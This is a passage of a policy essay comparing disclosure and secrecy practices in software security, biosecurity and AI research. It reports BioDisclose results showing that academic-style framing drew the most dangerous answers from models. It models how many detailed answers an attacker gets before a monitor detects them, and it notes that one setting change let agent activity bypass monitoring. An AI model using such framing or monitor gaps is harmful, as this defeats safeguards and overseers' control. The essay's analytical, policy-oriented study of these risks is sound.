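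A finder can instead let the deadline pass without publishing, but a vendor that sees this happen several times has little reason to fear the next deadline. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's public list nearly three weeks after its launch. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without appearing on the list, and another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. VulnCheck also thought that Anthropic's policy contradicted itself about when the company would publish.

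### How quickly a shared secret weakens

A simple calculation shows why the list with the most readers has the shortest deadline. Let *p* be the chance that one signatory leaks the secret in a given month. She stays silent with a chance of 1 − *p*. If everyone behaves independently, the chance that *n* people all stay silent for *t* months is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *nt* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

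1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

This table assumes that each person has a 1% chance of leaking in a month. That number is for illustration, since nobody has measured it.

| People who know | Half a month | One month | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 39.5% | 77.9% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 39.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% | Over 99.9% |

In the formula, the number of people who know and the length of time they keep the secret affect the risk equally, so 100 people who know for half a month create as much risk as 50 who know for a month. A custodian that wants to admit more readers without increasing the risk has to shorten the secrecy in proportion or find people who are less likely to leak.

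The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Suppose 50 signatories read the files on one server, which has a 1% chance of being hacked each month, and the files can leak no other way. The chance of a leak in a month is then 1%, not the 39.5% that independence would imply, because all 50 share the same risk. In that case, the custodian should spend its money on securing the server, since turning away additional readers would not reduce the risk.

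Other connections between people raise the risk. Someone who is one of 100 suspects may feel safer leaking than someone who is one of three. A journalist who hears a rumour from one member can ask the others to confirm it. Each new member also makes it easier to believe that somebody else will talk anyway. In these cases *p* grows with the size of the group, so the table understates the risk of a long list.

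An average leak rate can also hide differences between members. If nine members of a group would never leak and the tenth has a 10% chance of leaking each month, the average is still 1%, and the chance of a leak over three months is 27.1%, close to the table's 26.0%. But removing the tenth member would eliminate the risk. Vetting is worthwhile only if it can identify that person, and checking for a university email address probably can't.

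The formula leaves out people who never signed. If outsiders have a chance *r* of making the same discovery in any month, and this is independent of the leaks, the secret survives only if both groups are silent. The chance that it gets out becomes:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*) × (1 − *r*)^*t*

With no signatories and *r* at 5%, the secret has a 14.3% chance of getting out within three months. Sharing it with ten people at the usual 1% each raises this to 36.6%. If *r* is 30%, the chance is already 65.7% before anyone signs, and sharing it with ten people raises it only to 74.6%. Telling more defenders therefore adds less risk when outsiders are likely to find the same thing soon.

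This supports the kernel team's rule. If several people find the same bug on the same day, *r* is so high that a private list protects almost nothing, and it still keeps people from working on the repair together. But the argument depends on the team's impression of how often this happens, and the team has an interest in reducing its workload. A published count of duplicate reports would make the rule easier to judge.

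### Embargoes that ended early and late

On 30 April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag, which let any user of a machine take full control of it. He told the linux-distros list on the afternoon of 7 May and proposed a five-day embargo. The details were public four hours later, before the distributions had a finished patch. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*, Kim said that "an unrelated third party" had published the exploit, so he released his own account the same day at the maintainers' request.

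No signatory seems to have caused this. The proposed fix was already public, with no mention of its importance, and someone else apparently recognised what it was for. Under the 1% formula, a five-day embargo among 50 people would have had about an 8% chance of leaking. The danger came from outside the list, so a stricter promise from its members would not have helped.

A week later, another kernel flaw went public less than three and a half hours after it reached the list, though the finder had planned to wait until 20 May. But other serious flaws stayed secret until the agreed time. In June and July, finders reported to the list two ways for a program to break out of a virtual machine, the software compartment that separates one cloud customer from another. They asked for five days of secrecy each time, and each flaw stayed secret for about that long.

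Openwall (2026) records 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. Openwall (2025) records 44 from January to July 2025, with a median of 7.01 days. There were 91 reports in the same months of 2026, so finders were using embargoes about twice as often, for about as long. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that embargoes have died. However, the figures cover only flaws that someone chose to bring to the list, and a finder who followed the kernel's new rule would have posted the flaw publicly instead.

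At least one report exceeded the 14-day maximum embargo in every month from January to September 2026. The finder of one kernel flaw expected to publish it on 31 March, but it did not appear on the public list until 7 May. The year's longest delay was nearly 58 days, for a report whose finder wanted 90. That report appeared on the public list with a subject line describing it as "AI slop". Two of the other long delays were partly clerical, because the flaws had already appeared elsewhere and nobody had posted the required notice.

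The finder may also agree to a long delay. Project Zero has extended its deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest deadline was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services all had to prepare repairs, so 90 days would have been very short. The flaws that are slowest to repair tend to be the hardest to keep secret, because many people have to know about them for a long time. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of leaking per month, the chance of a leak over 216 days is about 97%.

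Formal confidentiality agreements have also had to change. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to search for software flaws, and its partners had asked for confidentiality over what they found. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the company later loosened the agreements so that partners could share important findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because most of them were outside the programme. The agreements were reasonable for a few early partners, but they had begun to keep warnings from people responsible for exposed systems. A custodian should decide in advance who can approve wider sharing, rather than leave this to whichever partner wanted the secrecy.

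The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers avoided most of these problems because it handled only a few dozen manuscripts and left the authors free to publish. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a large group can keep a secret for years. It suggests that specialists will accept a check on their work if it is quick and they keep the final decision. The same procedure would fail if authors sent the agency 5,000 manuscripts a year. The kernel's security team has had this problem with the volume of bug reports.

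### What carries over to biology

A supplier that hasn't patched a flaw in its DNA screening software is in the same position as any other software vendor. CERT/CC's 45 days before disclosure would be a sensible starting point, with a shorter period if someone was already exploiting the flaw.

A deadline works by forcing a repair, so it would achieve nothing for the redesigned toxin sequences. Vaccines, treatments and better detection may eventually reduce the danger, but no single vendor is responsible for them, and the threat of embarrassment won't produce them by a set date. When the review date for such material arrives, the custodian should have to justify continuing the restriction, preferably to someone outside the organisation, or else release the files.

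Keeping such a secret for years requires extraordinary discretion. If a custodian wants ten people to know something for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of a leak, each person's chance of leaking it in any month can be only about 0.004%, or roughly one leak per person every 1,950 years. No vetting committee can promise that level of discretion. A custodian can reduce the risk more by giving fewer people the complete files, which is another reason to run the Kampala programmer's software on the custodian's own computers and send her only the result.

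Project Zero's early notices would work less well in biology. The group can name a product without helping attackers because all complicated software has flaws. In biology, the news that something is possible may be the most valuable part of the secret, as the Corson panel thought it was for technology in general. A rival laboratory would learn what to attempt from a notice that a new strain of bird flu spreads between mammals. It would learn much less from a notice that a custodian holds restricted material on DNA screening, with the date of the material's next review.

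The kernel's treatment of reproducers is a better model. A custodian could publish how often screening programs fail and what their makers should change, but withhold the sequences that show exactly how to defeat the programs. Openwall's rule on leaks would also transfer easily. Signatories should report a leak to the custodian at once and find out how far it has spread, and they are more likely to do so if they don't automatically lose access for an honest mistake.

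Rediscovery also has different consequences in biology. When several people find the same software bug, publishing it helps the kernel team because everyone can start on the patch. If several laboratories can design the same toxin, secrecy no longer stops laboratories with similar skills, but it may still stop someone less skilled who would need to copy the finished sequence. Biologists should therefore not adopt the rule that whatever an AI tool helped to find is already public. A custodian that learns of a rediscovery should ask who could have made it, and keep the restriction as long as the people it worries about could not make the same discovery.

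## How AI research restricts findings, models and evaluators

IBBIS sends files to the people it approves. AI companies also let people use a model without handing it over, and a few have let outside evaluators inspect their work and publish reports about it. OpenAI put several of these restrictions into one agreement, the NDA for its biological jailbreak bounty. Separate terms would be better, because a company can end someone's access to a model by closing their account, but it can't take back a finding they have already learned.

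| What the agreement covers | What the recipient gets | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A finding or dataset | A copy, or knowledge that needs no copy | Ask for the copy back or go to court; the recipient still knows what it showed |
| Use of a model on the company's computers | Answers to requests | Read the requests, refuse some and close the account; the user keeps the answers |
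| An evaluator's review | A view of internal systems, documents and staff | End the access and, if the contract allows, cut passages from the report |

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues compared how biologists, security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous information. They point out that a lab can publish a withheld result later but can't undo publication, and that trying to hide a published result may make matters worse. They want labs that are deeply uncertain about a danger to weigh this difference. That is a fair reason to pause before publishing, but withholding also has irreversible effects. A health laboratory that needed the bird flu details in early 2012 could not have recovered the months it spent without them.

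### Conjecture's three levels

Research on aligning AI can turn up ways to make it more capable. Conjecture, a company that does such research, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) to stop those discoveries from hastening artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. The policy covers code, techniques and theories that would let others train neural networks faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a particular public training method, because the company feared that its interest would draw attention to the method.

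Staff assign each project to one of three levels:

- **Secret** projects have a written list of the people who know about them, and members may not tell anyone else.
- **Private** projects are open to named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation, but nobody may publish anything about them. Conjecture tells staff to use this level sparingly because its boundaries are vague.
- **Public** projects are open to everyone. Conjecture assumes that it can never withdraw this information, a rule it calls "No take-back-sies".

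One senior person, the infohazard coordinator, knows about every secret and private project. A member who wants to let someone new into a secret project first asks the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute and can veto even a unanimous choice.

Under Conjecture's policy, restricting a project is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify saying no. A secret project can become private only if the coordinator and every member consent. A private project can be published only if every member consents and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy.

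Commenters on the policy noticed that the unanimity rule makes restrictions on a secret harder to relax as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of three would reach unanimity 73% of the time, and a team of ten only 35% of the time. Larger teams are also more likely to leak, so the rule keeps restrictions longest on the secrets most likely to get out. Requiring a large majority would be more sensible.

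Other commenters worried that teams might wait months for a busy coordinator's permission to consult a colleague who could have helped. One suggested preparing approved statements in advance, so that staff could say something more useful about secret work than that they can't discuss it.

Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign NDAs that repeat the policy. Anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job, including senior leaders, but the company promises leniency for mistakes. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, the next person in the chain of succession has to decide whether to dismiss him, even though that person is his subordinate. Conjecture said it might bring in outside reviewers for such cases, which would be much fairer. It relied mostly on the threat of reputational damage to restrain people at other organisations, and thought this was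 enough in such a small field.

### Sorting findings by danger

Conjecture's levels specify who may know something, but the coordinator and project leader have to judge how dangerous it is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for the whole field, with a four-level disclosure ladder and a procedure for resolving disputes over information hazards. The ladder is meant to reconcile transparency with information hazards and commercial confidentiality.

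Using one set of access levels for both safety and commercial restrictions is practical, since a company may have both reasons for withholding the same document. But it could also make it easier to present a trade secret as a danger, so authors should have to state their reason for withholding each item.

Navaie also examined how often anyone checks alignment research. In a pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its central claim. Only one met the study's standard for transparency. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Anyone could cite these papers, so a formal duty of secrecy probably isn't the main reason for the lack of checks. Still, withholding more results would make outside checks harder in a field where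 they are already rare.

*BioDisclose*, a test of AI models published in July 2026, is a good example of sorting material by danger. Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which someone seeks dangerous biomedical information, and phrased each one in 20 ways, for example as part of a dissertation or a historical record. They sent the 480 prompts to five models and graded the 2,400 answers. The counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from each model's percentages.

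| Level | What the answer contains | Number of answers | How the authors would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A refusal or safe redirection | 1,410 | Openly, after routine screening |
| 1 | General concepts | 120 | Openly, after routine screening |
| 2 | Specific details or some of the steps | 810 | With redactions where necessary |
| 3 | A complete procedure | 60 | Only under controlled access |

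The authors would also publish their grading rules, code, overall results and the scenarios with the dangerous details removed. Other researchers could then check most of the method without seeing a working procedure.

This approach depends on accurate grading. In a sample of 250 answers, the paper's automatic grader caught about 91% of those that people had rated level 2 or 3. If someone relied on the grader alone, they would release about 9% of these detailed answers as harmless, so a person should read each answer before anyone publishes it.

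Zhu and colleagues say researchers who want the restricted material should state their purpose, intended use, plan for handling the data and relevant institutional affiliation. Approved users should agree not to pass the material on, use it to make systems more capable or reproduce sensitive content in public. They may receive only the part they need. The proposal doesn't name a custodian, a penalty for breaking these terms or a way to contest a refusal. The programmer in Kampala can explain to the IBBIS committee why she has no employer, but here she wouldn't know who would consider her explanation.

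Researchers who withhold a finding may also worry that someone else will publish it first and take the credit. Wasil and colleagues recommend storing such findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would serve the same purpose as a signatory's dated records.

### Letting people use a model

An AI developer can share a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or keep them and let people send requests to the model. Keeping the weights lets the developer restrict what each user can do, an arrangement Wasil and colleagues call structured access.

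They also describe staged release, in which a developer releases increasingly powerful versions of a model over time. If people misuse an early version, the developer can withhold the next one. But it can't recover weights it has already released, so it needs to be as careful with the first release as with the last.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists controls for outside evaluators that would also suit other trusted users. The controls include company-managed devices, time limits on sessions, activity logs, software that looks for unusual behaviour, and terms for revoking access. A custodian could use few of them on a file already on someone else's laptop.

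Even with these controls, users keep every answer they receive. In the BioDisclose test, the share of prompts that drew detailed or complete answers ranged from 9.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Complete procedures made up less than 6% of each model's answers.

If a company's monitor detected one dangerous request in ten, and the company closed the user's account at the first detection, an attacker would send ten requests on average, including the detected one. The attacker would get about one detailed answer at the lowest disclosure rate and about six at the highest. If the monitor detected half the requests, the averages would fall to about 0.2 and 1.3 answers. Someone who received a dataset would have all of it from the first day, however good the custodian's monitoring was.

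The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. A skilled attacker would reuse the phrasing that worked best and might open new accounts, so these averages are probably too low for them. But some of the answers may be useless. Zhu and colleagues graded how specific they were, not whether anyone could act on them.

A company can also improve a model's safeguards after people have started using it, but a custodian can't add a filter to a dataset it has already sent out. OpenAI's filters blocked 93 of the 480 prompts before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer. Of the prompts that got through, 26.6% drew a detailed or complete answer, compared with 21.5% of all prompts.

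Prompts that looked like academic work were the most successful on average, drawing detailed or complete answers 43.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for prompts that asked the model to play a role. A company that relaxes its safeguards for scientists should check who is making the request, because anyone can phrase a question as research.

Some models also produce findings that need their own rules. If Anthropic ended a Glasswing partner's use of Mythos, the partner would still know about the software flaws Mythos had found. An agreement should therefore state separately who may use the model and who may learn what it finds.

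### What an evaluator may publish

AI companies decide what goes into the long reports they publish on the safety of their models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". As a remedy, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company followed its safety commitments and report incidents.

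METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, once worked under much looser arrangements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and says METR did not yet have formal commitments on access. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely.

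In July and August, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clarify questions and deal with gaps in earlier drafts. The evaluators still couldn't query the model involved.

Like a reporter who signs a custodian's agreement, an evaluator helps the public only if she can report her conclusions. Charnock and colleagues set out four ways to handle publication:

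| What the public receives | What readers can judge | What they can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Whether a review took place at all |
| A statement that the review occurred | Who was involved, the purpose and the dates | What the evaluators found |
| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions |
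| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | Anything the developer redacted |

A private review can still help a company repair its safeguards. Anthropic fixed one monitoring fault within 24 hours of METR finding it. But reporting only that a review occurred may mislead readers who take the company's willingness to be reviewed as a sign that it did well.

A contract for a summary or detailed report may also have an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause could persuade more companies to take part, but they want guarantees that developers can't block evaluators' findings.

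Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable, and developers block three of the unfavourable reports. Six of the seven reports that readers see (86%) are then favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews. Careful readers might guess that a review with dates but no findings went badly, but only if they knew the company had originally agreed to a report. Otherwise, a blocked report looks the same as a review whose findings were never going to be published. Companies should therefore announce, before a review begins, what kind of report it will produce.

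Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could correct factual errors or request narrow redactions, but the evaluator would decide the final text and tell readers whether any redaction affected her conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation and a timetable for carrying out the rest.

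Evaluators may still have to sign NDAs, leave documents on the company's premises and follow rules about storing or deleting their notes. These terms reasonably protect trade secrets and security details. They become a problem if the developer controls the notes so tightly that an evaluator can't support a finding the developer disputes. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also soften her conclusions. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and requiring a waiting period before evaluators join the developer or a competitor.

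Some findings may be too dangerous to publish but too serious to leave with the company. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report these first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another independent body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. The agency could receive a largely unredacted report. This would give officials the details they need without publishing those details, provided that the agency could protect the report from public-records requests. The contract should also preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights in case this process fails.

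### Amodei's limits on redaction

According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei would let Anthropic remove information from evaluators' reports if it is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The company could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would otherwise publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

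OpenAI had a much broader right to redact during the Hugging Face investigation, covering any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR and Redwood still published their methods and evidence, the limits on their access, and an account of how much the redactions mattered. OpenAI evidently didn't redact everything it could have, but readers shouldn't have to depend on a company's restraint.

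The weakest part of Amodei's proposal is the exception for commercially sensitive information. News that a company's safeguards had failed could drive away customers or investors, and Infobae cites a report that Anthropic wants a valuation of $2 trillion when it first sells shares to the public. An unfavourable finding may therefore be commercially sensitive, and the company could use the exception to justify removing it. The contract could prevent this by allowing the company to withhold details of how a product works, but not the fact that a safeguard failed.

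In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI. A law could set the same limits on redaction for every developer. Without such a law, each company can negotiate its own terms, and evaluators who ask for more freedom may lose the work to others who ask for less.

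### Whether secrecy for safety protects profits

AI companies may call information dangerous when they mainly want to keep it from competitors. Anthropic's redactions give some idea of how often safety is the stated reason. In early 2026, according to METR (2026), the company gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it.

The evaluators counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four covered commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property.

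Most of these redactions were therefore commercial, but Anthropic hadn't disguised them as safety measures. METR thought that publishing the five passages would harm the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one passage. This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion, but it covers only one report, by a company that had chosen to show an evaluator what it had redacted.

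Companies can also leave information out of a report altogether, which is harder to detect than a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions non-public evidence that Anthropic had excluded from a report. METR had seen some of it through other work, but had not reviewed whether excluding it was appropriate. For an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment was likely to depend on. METR was unable to publish the responses, so readers had to trust that they supported METR's conclusions.

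Commercial and safety motives are hardest to separate in research that makes AI more capable. Wasil and colleagues argue that secrecy can widen the gap between the leading labs and their competitors, which would give the leaders more time for safety research. A company that cared only about profit would want the same gap. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the leading labs being relatively responsible, and that if they aren't, concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable.

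The same authors note, however, that publishing research can attract investors and talented staff, so a lab that withholds a result may be giving up money. Conjecture's policy also excluded information that would merely damage the company's reputation. This is a useful safeguard because an employee can point to it if a manager tries to classify embarrassing information as hazardous.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that companies need to redact only the hazardous details. BioDisclose supports this for biology, since it can publish the scores and most of the answers while restricting the complete procedures. An evaluator can similarly report that one setting defeats a monitor without naming the setting. But the reply doesn't work for a technique that trains AI models faster, because the technique itself is the hazard that Conjecture wanted to contain. It is also what a competitor would pay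 for.

One test of a company's motive for secrecy is whether it would share the information with rivals that face the same danger. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models puts all their users at risk. A company that keeps it from the public for safety reasons should be willing to warn the other developers in confidence, and a refusal would suggest that it cared more about competition than safety.

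The test can't settle disputes over faster training, because telling a rival about the technique would spread the hazard. Someone with no financial interest in the answer would have to judge the company's claim. Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards drawn from safety and security teams. They would have the right expertise, but if the company paid their salaries, they would be poor judges of whether its claim was a commercial excuse. At least one member should come from outside the company and have the right to record a disagreement.

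### Biology, software security and AI compared

Software, biology and AI differ most in how much power they give to the person who wants to publish. Someone who finds a software flaw can set a deadline that a reluctant vendor can't extend. In biology, IBBIS decides who receives the Microsoft team's files. It has ties to the study but is separate from the company. An AI developer usually owns the model, holds the evidence and has to agree before an evaluator can examine either. Giving evaluators a fixed publication date and control over their reports would bring AI closer to software practice. Narrow redactions could still protect dangerous details.

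| | Biology | Software security | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | An open paper, with dangerous files available only to approved applicants | A private report to the vendor, followed by publication | Secrecy for Conjecture's capability research; hosted use for restricted models; developer review before evaluators publish |
| **Duration** | No fixed end for the IBBIS files; release if the risk subsides | Usually 14, 45 or 90 days, depending on who handles the report | No fixed end for Conjecture's secrets; Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' reports every three months |
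| **Gatekeeper** | The custodian's expert committee | The finder, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The developer |
| **Sanction** | Loss of access or a contract claim, if the agreement provides for them | Expulsion from a private list; publication without a patch if the vendor is late | Dismissal for staff, a closed account for users, lost access for evaluators |
| **Treatment of refusal** | No files, but freedom to publish independent work | Possible loss of payment or legal protection, but freedom to publish independent findings | No restricted access, but evaluators can still test models available to the public |
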